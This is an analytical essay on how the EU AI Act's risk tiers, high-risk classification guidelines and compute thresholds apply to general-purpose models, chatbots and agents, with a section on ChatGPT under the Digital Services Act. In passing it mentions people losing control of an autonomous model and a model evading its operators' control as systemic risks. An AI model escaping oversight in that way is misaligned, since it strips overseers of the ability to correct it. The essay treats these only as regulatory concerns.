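# How well risk-based AI regulation fits general-purpose models

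## What do risk-based AI laws classify, and how are general-purpose models made?

Risk-based regulation places stricter duties on products that might do more harm. Governments have long used it for machinery, medicines and medical devices, and in the 2020s legislators began to apply it to artificial intelligence. The most detailed such law in force is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its drafters began with products that have one known use, such as software that sorts job applications. While they were still negotiating, general-purpose AI models became central to the industry. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers disagree about how well risk-based law fits them.

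### Sorting products by risk

Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the expected harm. Regulators seldom calculate this for a single product. Instead, legislators sort products into classes in advance and attach duties to each class.

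EU medical-device law has four main classes. The maker of a plain bandage can declare for itself that the product meets the rules, while the maker of a pacemaker needs clinical evidence and approval from an outside certifier, known as a notified body, before selling it. Similarly, machinery law lets most manufacturers check their own machines but sets stricter procedures for a list of more dangerous types. Medicines face even stricter rules. They must go through trials before they are authorised, and the authorisation covers particular conditions and doses. This approach is attractive because it directs money and attention to where harm is likely and lets sellers find out beforehand which rules apply. Recital 26 of the AI Act adopts the same principle of proportion, with rules that fit "the intensity and scope of the risks".

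Classifying products this way requires someone to know, before the sale, what the product is for, whom it will affect and roughly how it will behave. Product law gets much of this information from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider gives for the product in its instructions and marketing. The same length of tubing can fall into different medical-device classes depending on the use its maker sells it for. The AI Act adopted this approach. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law and concentrates on the provider of an AI system, who has the role that the manufacturer has in that older law.

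### The two tracks of the AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot or a CV screener. A model is the trained component inside a system, and under Recital 97 a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model.

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's overview *AI Act* illustrates with examples. The top level covers practices that the Act bans outright, which now number nine and include social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second level covers high-risk systems, which carry the strict product duties. A system can be high-risk under product law if it is a regulated product that needs outside certification, or a safety component of one. The Commission's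 example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and reach adequate accuracy and security. Deployers, the organisations that use the system in their own work, have lighter duties.

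The third level consists of transparency duties. People should know that they are talking to a machine, and generators of synthetic images must mark their output. All other applications, such as spam filters, count as minimal risk, and the Act imposes almost no requirements on them. The Commission's original impact assessment, which Kutterer cites, estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

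The AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, which sets two levels of duties. Every provider must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some openly released models are exempt from some of these duties. The upper level applies to models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* gives two examples: a model might lower the barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, or people might lose control of a model that acts autonomously. Providers at this level must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary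 Code of Practice describes how they can do so.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the upper level if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

The European Parliament's research service writes in *AI Act* (2025) that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. This summary is useful but slightly too simple. The Act's chapter on models uses capability as a proxy for risk, as the name of the upper level shows ("models with systemic risk"), and the number of users can also count towards placing a model in that level. According to the Commission's questions and answers, even a model behind the state of the art may pose systemic risk through its reach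 or through scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it do more than answer a single question.

The model chapter probably mixes risk-based regulation with regulation of the technology itself. The basic duties apply to any general-purpose model, whatever its risk, while the heavier ones depend on an estimate of how much harm the model could do. Pagallo (2025), in *LLMs meet the AI Act*, borrows a distinction between a "ladder", which sorts uses of a technology by their risk, and a "switch", which regulates the technology as such. The Commission's first draft was plainly a ladder, and Pagallo treats systemic risk as a new level added to it. But the Commission explains that the model rules apply to a model "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use", which looks more like a switch. Kutterer, writing before the final text was available, found it hard to settle whether the model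 rules had abandoned the risk-based approach, as critics charged.

Both tracks apply when someone builds a product on a general-purpose model. Suppose a software company builds a CV screener on another company's model. The model's provider must meet the duties for models, the software company must meet the high-risk duties for the screener, and the employer who uses it is the deployer. If one company makes both the model and the screener, it must meet both sets of duties. A general-purpose chatbot that people use directly is also a system. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *General-purpose AI models* that such a system can become part of a high-risk system, and the high-risk rules then apply.

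### Why the model chapter came late

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on models. It asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the providers and users of systems. According to Kutterer, the Commission mostly had in mind narrow models trained for tasks such as classifying images or text, and assumed that anyone who built a high-risk system would get the necessary information from suppliers.

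The member states changed their position more than once while negotiating in the Council. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. France, which held it next, drafted a new title on general-purpose AI that extended some high-risk duties to systems used in high-risk settings. In December 2022, under the Czech presidency, the Council settled on a version of the French idea and left the details to later legislation. Kutterer points out that, under this version, a model provider could have escaped regulation by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of use.

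The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By January ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. The European Parliament, which was moving more slowly, had time to react. In June 2023 it voted to require developers to design, test and analyse the models themselves, whatever their eventual use. Whether to regulate model developers at all remained among the most heavily lobbied questions until negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The agreement combined elements of the Parliament's text with the Council's structure and added the category of systemic risk.

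The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to begin in stages. Two years later the EU changed the stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the Parliament's research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the dates as they now stand:

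| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties for systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
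| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So the high-risk requirements, which legislators designed first, will apply last. In December 2026 an employer can still use a CV screener that meets none of them, while the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, already has enforcement powers over the model on which the screener is built. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. High-risk systems already on the market before their compliance date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030.

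### How developers make and release a model

A large language model begins as a network of random numbers, called parameters or weights, which pre-training adjusts. The developer collects a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from those before it. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the error for that token is −log p. The error is about 0.7 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one in two, and about 6.9 if it gave one in a thousand. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

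That procedure includes no specific goals for translation, chemistry or programming. The network picks up such abilities because they help with prediction. For example, a network that can do arithmetic will make fewer errors on pages that contain sums. Image and sound models have different training targets, but their developers also mostly set a general task, and the abilities develop during training.

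A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also collect judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks many times, often ones with checkable results such as mathematics problems or code, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests.

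Developers test models throughout this process, and more intensively before release. Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. Some tests measure capability, which is what the model can do when testers push it to its best, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do in ordinary use. These can differ widely. For example, a model may be able to write a computer virus but almost always refuse to do so.

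Recital 97 lists several ways to release a model, including software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads and physical copies. Customers using an interface send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse, add filters or quickly replace the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers that users can more easily remove or circumvent safeguards on open-weight models.

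Finally, someone connects the model to tools. A language model only produces output, but a surrounding program can treat some of that output as commands. The model writes a search query or a line of code, the program runs it and feeds back the result, and the model generates the next step. A model that carries out a task through many such steps is an agent. It can send e-mails, spend money or change files, even though its weights may be identical to those of an ordinary chatbot. In its list of AI types for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, the 2026 amendment puts agentic AI under "emerging" technologies.

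### What sets these models apart from older products

The provider of credit-scoring software knows which decision its product will affect, but a general-purpose model has many uses that its provider cannot fully predict. A bank, a hospital and a pupil doing homework may all use the same model at once. The legal definition requires "significant generality", and Recital 98 suggests a rough yardstick of at least a billion parameters and training on a large amount of data. Providers can learn afterwards how people use a model if they run it themselves, but may never find out if they have published the weights.

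Developers also discover a model's abilities by testing, whereas the designer of a lift starts from a rated load. They choose the data, the size of the network and the training tasks, then test what the resulting model can do. They can partly forecast the results, because the average prediction error falls fairly regularly as models grow, but it is much harder to predict which tasks a model with a given error will be able to do. Kutterer lists research on unpredictable gains from scale among the reasons regulation came to seem urgent. One success in testing proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt or left out a tool.

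Medicines are the nearest precedent, since chemists also learn from trials what a molecule does, and doctors prescribe drugs for conditions outside the authorisation. But a drug's molecule stays the same, while a model's behaviour depends on its setting and on later changes. For example, the recitals of the 2026 amendment list possible safeguards for systems that might generate intimate images without consent: data cleaning, refusal training, prompt design, output filters, restrictions on use and abuse detection. The first two change the model, but the rest belong to the product around it, which a different company may run. If that company leaves them out, its product is riskier even though the model's weights are the same.

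Further training can change a model's weights after release. The Commission treats successive stages of development as one model and does not count every later fine-tuning as a new model. It has also called it an important question which safeguards belong to the model and which to the system, but its Q&A does not resolve it.

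## Can a model with no fixed purpose be placed in a risk tier by its use?

A general-purpose model cannot be high-risk on its own under the AI Act, because the test for high-risk status in Article 6 applies to AI systems. The test becomes relevant only once someone has built a product around the model, and the product's classification then depends mostly on what the builder says it is for. This works well for many such products but badly for the most familiar one, the open chatbot.

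The main guide to Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Comments were due by 23 July, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies will probably follow them anyway, because their regulators will use the same guidelines.

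### How a system becomes high-risk

One route into the high-risk tier relies on existing product law and covers AI in regulated products that an outside body must certify. On a plain reading, AI in a product that its maker may certify alone stays out of the tier. But Osborne Clarke warns that the Commission interprets this condition broadly, which would bring in more products than many businesses had assumed.

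The other route is the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk by this route only if its intended purpose includes one of the specific uses listed under an area. For example, a tool that answers new employees' questions about company policy belongs to the area of employment, but the Commission places it outside the listed use for recruitment. Adding a human reviewer makes no difference at this step, because it does not change the system's intended purpose.

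A system on the list can still escape through Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter. The provider has to show that the system is meant to do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
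- do preparatory work for an assessment.

In all four cases the system should have no material influence on the decision. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. The filter is not available on the product route or for any system that profiles people. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's performance at work, health or reliability.

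The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Its examples from hiring show where it would draw the line:

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Searches online platforms and produces a shortlist of candidates | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set | Exempt through the filter |
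| Chooses the qualifications itself, then recommends applicants on that basis | High-risk |
| Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Exempt through the filter |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt through the filter |
| Helps an applicant adapt a CV to a job advertisement | Outside the listed use |

Some of these tools could run on the same software. A program that compares a CV with a job advertisement is high-risk if a recruiter uses it to choose among applicants, and unregulated in this respect if an applicant uses it to improve the CV. That seems right, since only the recruiter's use can shut someone out of a job. This example is also the best argument for sorting AI by use, because inspecting the model would not reveal the difference.

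The procedure depends on the intended purpose, so the provider settles the tier before the product goes on sale, largely by consulting its own description of the product. If that description includes a use listed in Annex III, the system can be high-risk before anyone has used it that way. Otherwise, the system cannot be high-risk under that annex, even if customers later put it to a listed use.

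### One model in three products

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and three other companies build products on it. The first makes a CV screener that ranks applicants. That company is the screener's provider, and the employers who buy it are deployers. The screener is high-risk because Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications and the evaluation of candidates. The filter does not exempt it, since ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. The screener is still high-risk if a recruiter makes the final choice. According to the European Commission, it is enough that the system appreciably influences the decision, for example by putting some applicants at the top of a list.

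The second company makes a triage tool that decides which patients in an emergency department should be seen first. The company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer, although a hospital that built such a tool and ran it under its own name would be the provider. This tool is high-risk too, but the rule that makes it so depends on what it does. If it ranks patients without making a clinical assessment or diagnosis, it falls under Annex III's entry on emergency services. If it qualifies as a medical device and needs outside assessment, it is high-risk under product law. Because the product duties begin later than those for Annex III, a tool that makes clinical assessments may have eight months longer to comply than one that only ranks patients.

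The third company sells an app that helps people write stories. Neither route applies, so the app has no high-risk duties. Its provider may still have to meet the transparency rules in Article 50, which cover machine-generated text as well as images.

The model's developer has the same duties under the model chapter in all three cases. It does not become the provider of a high-risk system just because a customer has built one. This division is sensible because the maker of the CV screener chooses its input data, the instructions given to the model and how the ranking is presented. The maker can also test the screener on real applications, which the developer of a model with thousands of uses could hardly do for every customer.

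### The recruiter and the chatbot

Suppose the developer also offers the model to the public as a chatbot. A recruiter pastes in forty applications for one job and asks for the best five. The chatbot does the same work as the CV screener, possibly with the same weights, and a rejected applicant loses just as much.

The developer is the chatbot's provider, and the recruiter's employer is its deployer. The tier is much less clear because it depends on documents that the recruiter may never have read. The European Commission proposes a demanding test for these documents in paragraph 12 of the draft. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as ranking CVs with a chatbot is.

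A provider cannot necessarily avoid the high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service. If the terms forbid hiring decisions but the website shows a manager using the chatbot to compare candidates, the chatbot is still high-risk. The provider has to describe the limit clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. Terms that permit hiring uses if a person checks the result would presumably fail too, because human involvement does not change the classification.

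The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the paragraph as in effect creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and says this "may set a high bar". It points out that many providers explicitly advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration. The draft would close most of the loophole that Kutterer saw in the Council's 2022 text.

Under this test, however, a single listed purpose makes the whole system high-risk. If the chatbot is high-risk because recruiters may use it, it is also high-risk when a child uses it to write a story. The provider would presumably have to show that the chatbot is accurate enough for ranking applicants, marking exams, assessing credit and every other listed use the provider had failed to exclude. If the provider properly excludes them all, the chatbot leaves the tier for everyone, including a recruiter who ignores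 the exclusion. Tiers based on use are meant to separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, but they can only classify an open chatbot the same way for both.

Providers will probably respond by excluding the listed uses, which is far cheaper than meeting the duties for all of them. How well applicants are protected then depends on whether the exclusion prevents those uses in practice. A provider that runs the chatbot on its own computers could train it to refuse to rank applicants, or look for accounts that upload large numbers of CVs. But paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the system and does not mention technical barriers. A provider could satisfy it with consistent paperwork even if the chatbot still ranked applicants for anyone who asked.

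It is also uncertain whether the Court of Justice would accept the Commission's reading. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and it has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for uses outside that purpose. The Commission itself insists on this distinction, but two paragraphs later, in paragraph 12, it uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. A provider could object that saying nothing about hiring is different from specifying it. The Commission could reply that a company that advertises a product for almost every use has specified those uses. That reply is convincing if the advertising mentions work with job applications, but weaker if the provider has only published a chat window with little explanation.

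If the exclusion holds, the duties may pass to the recruiter's employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and the European Commission mentions general-purpose systems when discussing this rule. It is not obvious that typing a request into a chatbot changes its purpose, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25. If typing a request is enough, a small firm could become responsible for the technical documentation and data quality of a system that it cannot inspect or alter. Otherwise, nobody has a provider's duties for the ranking. The employer would still have to obey other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, but applicants would lack the AI Act's main protection.

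The filter does not solve the problem, because it applies to what a provider intends a system to do, and no provider sells an open chatbot for a single narrow task. If the recruiter asked the chatbot only to copy the applicants' qualifications into a table, the task would be close to the procedural ones that the Commission exempts, but her next message could ask which applicant looks strongest.

### Agents that choose their own steps

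An agent makes the purpose even harder to determine. Without asking for a ranking, the recruiter can tell the agent to fill a warehouse job by Friday. It may then search for candidates, read their CVs, write to some of them and arrange interviews. Choosing whom to write to is selection, and neither she nor the agent's provider specified how to do it.

The European Commission's draft addresses part of this problem. It counts components that together influence a decision about a person as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a CV screener into harmless-looking parts. The same rule covers agents that coordinate through linked actions. The filter does not exempt a component of such a system, even if the component would qualify on its own. A company that sells a hiring agent made up of a CV reader, a scorer and an e-mail program is therefore selling one high-risk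 system, even though the CV reader alone might have been exempt.

This rule still requires that the linked actions serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. It covers an agent sold for hiring, but a general office agent raises the same difficulty as the chatbot. Suppose a company buys an agent to manage calendars. The Commission treats interview scheduling as exempt because it contributes nothing to the choice of candidates. But if someone tells the agent to fill ten interview slots with sensible people from a pool of forty applicants, the agent is choosing candidates. The provider had to classify the agent before selling it, and therefore before anyone gave it that task.

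Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) conclude in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that agents do not fit neatly into the Act's category of high-risk systems or its category of general-purpose models. Agents work across changing tasks and contexts, and much of the risk comes from decisions about how to deploy them. The study comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, and received support or input from CERRE members including Amazon and Microsoft. CERRE says that these members bear no responsibility for the study's contents.

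The conclusion needs a small correction, because the Act does cover agents. An agent with tools is legally an AI system, and its model falls under the chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk test fits agents poorly because it depends on a purpose fixed in advance. The Commission's draft, published six months after the study, keeps that test.

Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to first watch how well contracts, market pressure and existing duties control the risks of general-purpose systems, and then write guidance based on what works. They do not propose a new tier for agents, but they do want companies to share more information after a product is on sale. At present, providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release comparable to the duties on the most capable models. The Act also does not require these providers and the companies that build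 on their models to tell each other about serious incidents.

More sharing would suit agents, because their users will learn of many of their actions only afterwards. But it would do little for applicants whom an agent has already passed over, and waiting for market failures to appear means that some people will be harmed by them. Companies that sell models and cloud services also stand to gain from a slower approach. Their interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it is a reason to ask what would count as a failure and how soon the AI Office would have to act on one.

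### Fixed lists and their critics

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, makes a broader objection. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based at all. He acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, and states that the views are his own.

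Article 7 of the Act contains criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but Ebers finds no official document that explains how these criteria were used to choose the original entries. The Commission relied heavily on a public consultation with closed questions and suggested answers, and admitted in its impact assessment that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Council and Parliament then added more uses with little or no justification. Ebers calls the result a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

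The criticism of the method is persuasive, but "arbitrary" is too strong. Few people would deny that hiring, credit and asylum decisions can seriously harm the people they affect, and legislators could see this without a statistical study. The method's weakness will matter more when the Commission has to decide whether a new use belongs on the list, because it has no worked example to follow.

Ebers also objects to closed categories. Annex III describes typical cases and places systems in the tier without an assessment of how dangerous each one is. The categories therefore include some harmless tools, such as programs that detect duplicate records, whose providers must prove that the filter applies. They also miss some risky systems. A robot that talks to elderly people in care, or an app that gives exercise and nutrition advice, may affect someone's health without being a medical device.

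The 2026 draft partly confirms this reading. The Commission writes that the filter involves no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. A system that meets one of the four conditions and does no profiling is exempt even if some risk remains. If a system meets none of them, the provider cannot obtain an exemption by showing that it is safe.

Ebers also complains that the Act does not weigh benefits against risks. Suppose the most accurate version of the triage tool uses a neural network whose reasoning nobody can fully explain, while a simpler version is transparent but makes more mistakes. Under EU medical-device law, the manufacturer could argue that the accurate version's benefits outweigh its opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act, which would also apply to the tool, allows that trade-off. He thinks guidelines, standards and later amendments to the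 list could fix most of these faults without a new law.

There is still a good case for fixed lists, mainly because they provide legal certainty. A small company that writes recruitment software can look at Annex III and learn that its product is high-risk, without having to estimate the probability of discrimination and hope that a regulator agrees. The European Commission adds that an exhaustive list keeps the burden off most systems in the eight areas, and that the classification has the same effect in every member state. With case-by-case assessment, one country's authority might treat a CV screener as dangerous while another allowed it. Providers would also make most of these assessments themselves, and they have an interest in finding that the risk is low.

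The entries in Annex III also have the advantage of mostly describing uses rather than techniques. A program that ranks applicants by counting keywords falls under the same entry as one built on a large language model, so legislators did not have to rewrite that entry when the technology changed. They may still have to add new uses. The Act provides for a yearly review of the list and lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, but Ebers doubts that the Commission can keep up with AI.

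Case-by-case assessment would not help much with the open chatbot, because at the moment of sale it has thousands of possible uses. An assessor could examine the recruiter's use after it had begun, but somebody would first have to notice it. The difficulty comes from classifying a general product before anyone uses it, so a more flexible test applied at that stage would have the same problem.

Ebers's last criticism is of the model chapter. He argues that the duties for models with systemic risk contradict a risk-based approach, because a general-purpose model has no specific use from which to work out the risk. In his view, systemic risk concerns effects on society as a whole rather than the probability of a particular harm, so providers cannot specify or quantify it as they can other risks. Meyers and colleagues make the related complaint that sorting models by training compute was a significant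 shift from the original rules for systems, which were neutral between technologies.

Both are right that the model chapter works differently from Annex III, but Ebers draws too sharp a line between systemic risk and ordinary risk. The release of a dangerous pathogen with a model's help would harm society, but the risk of it still has a probability and a severity, as ordinary risks do, even if nobody can estimate them well.

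The chapter applies regardless of how a model is used, which is also its main strength. It covers the model behind the chatbot whether the user is a recruiter, a child or someone planning an attack, and legislators do not have to foresee and list each use first. In that respect, it makes the Act more durable than a list of uses could be on its own. But the chapter's duties include little that is specific to any particular use. A developer may have thoroughly tested whether its model can help with biological weapons and still know nothing about how fairly it ranks warehouse workers.

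### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

EU law can also regulate a chatbot by its number of users, whatever its intended purpose. The Digital Services Act, which governs online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to these duties (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

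The legal classification depends on what the service does. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that a service counts as a search engine under the Digital Services Act if people can use it to search more or less the whole web. ChatGPT qualified once it had web access. Its search function has 159.1 million users, well above the threshold for designation. OpenAI must now assess and reduce the risks of that function, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had argued for this classification three years earlier, see the decision as confirmation that the law can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

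Stan (2026) notes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the conversational part. The law shields platforms from some liability for what their users post, so if the EU had called the whole service a platform, OpenAI might have claimed that protection for text its own model wrote.

The two laws therefore deal with different parts of the same product. The Digital Services Act covers the risks a very large service may pose to the public, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. The AI Act's model chapter applies to the model wherever it runs, and its high-risk rules apply to systems with listed purposes. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model is part of a very large search engine or platform, a provider that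 complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to have met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. A model evading its operators' control would probably be such a risk, since it has little to do with search.

These rules do not clearly cover the recruiter's forty applications. If she pastes them into ChatGPT and asks for the best five, ChatGPT does not need to search the web, so the new duties probably do not apply to its answer. If she asks it to find more candidates online, she is using the search function. The AI Act may also apply to that request, because the Commission's draft lists searching online platforms for candidates as a high-risk use. Whether it applies depends on how OpenAI has described ChatGPT.

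## Does training compute pick out the riskiest models?

Since a list of uses cannot sort general-purpose models, the AI Act sorts them mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute identifies the largest and most expensive models fairly reliably, but it is a much weaker guide to which models are dangerous, and it is getting weaker as developers learn to train more capable models with less compute.

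### What counts towards the threshold

Article 51(2) sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The law presumes that a model trained with more than this has high-impact capabilities, which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 of these operations a second, so it would need more than 300 years at full speed to reach the threshold. Developers reach it in months by running thousands of chips at once.

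The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers usually know in advance because they plan training runs that use thousands of chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimate that a developer can be fairly certain of crossing the threshold a few days to a few weeks before the main run starts. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in a collection of work by outside experts, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

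Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The provider must submit this argument with its notification but, as Erben and colleagues point out, a provider that notifies before training has no model to test yet. It could compare the planned design with existing models, but it would have little other evidence.

It is also not obvious which operations to count. Recital 111 includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced. Erben and colleagues propose a more precise test. A computation would count if it directly updates the weights of the final model, or if it produces training inputs that depend on that model's current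 state. Their test gives these results:

| Computation | Does it count under the proposal? |
|---|---|
| The main pre-training run | Yes |
| Experiments that the developer abandons | No |
| Attempts that the model generates while it learns by reinforcement | Yes |
| A stronger model's detailed predictions, produced while a smaller model learns from them | Yes, but the stronger model's own training does not |
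| Text from another model that any developer could reuse | No |

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the last row conflicts with Recital 111. Their reason for departing from the recital is that a developer who trains on text from the web can hardly tell which pages a model wrote, let alone how much computation it used to write them. They would also let providers skip detailed accounting for minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total.

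### Two models on either side of the line

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

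Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

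DeepSeek-V3 is therefore at about a third of the threshold, although it is the larger model by total parameters. The estimate correctly counts only the active parameters, because the inactive ones take part in no calculations. Counting all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The formula leaves out some operations, especially for long texts. When Erben and colleagues calculated Llama's total in more detail, they got 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6% more than the formula gives. A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, which is in the usual range, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

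The two methods do not always agree this well. Across 23 estimates, their results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size would not change the classification of Llama or DeepSeek-V3, but it could change that of a model close to the threshold.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for finding models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their main reason is a set of regularities called scaling laws. A simple scaling law has the form

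L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's average prediction error, E is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If b were 0.15, for instance, ten times the compute would remove about 29% of the avoidable error. Models with lower prediction error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them, and people are likely to use them more widely and depend on them more.

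The first step of this argument has strong support. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models showing that error falls clearly as training compute rises. The next step, from lower error to greater capability, is weaker, because even average performance across many tasks follows compute only roughly. The step from capability to harm also depends on safeguards, on who uses the model and on how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept this, and call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

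Training compute predicts specific abilities poorly. This is a serious weakness for the risks the AI Act addresses, because whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, depends on a few specific abilities. It is still reasonable to look first at the largest models, because a model that is good at almost everything is more likely to be good at biology too.

Compute is easier to defend on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it is trained or count its users until it is released. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can in principle check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a university group that trains a small model stays well below the threshold and the heavier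 duties fall on companies that can afford them.

### More ability from less training

Better algorithms gradually let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match GPT-4 with about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and about half the threshold after two. The law would then presume that the old model has high-impact capabilities but would not presume this of the new one, even though the two are equally capable. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as recent examples of this progress.

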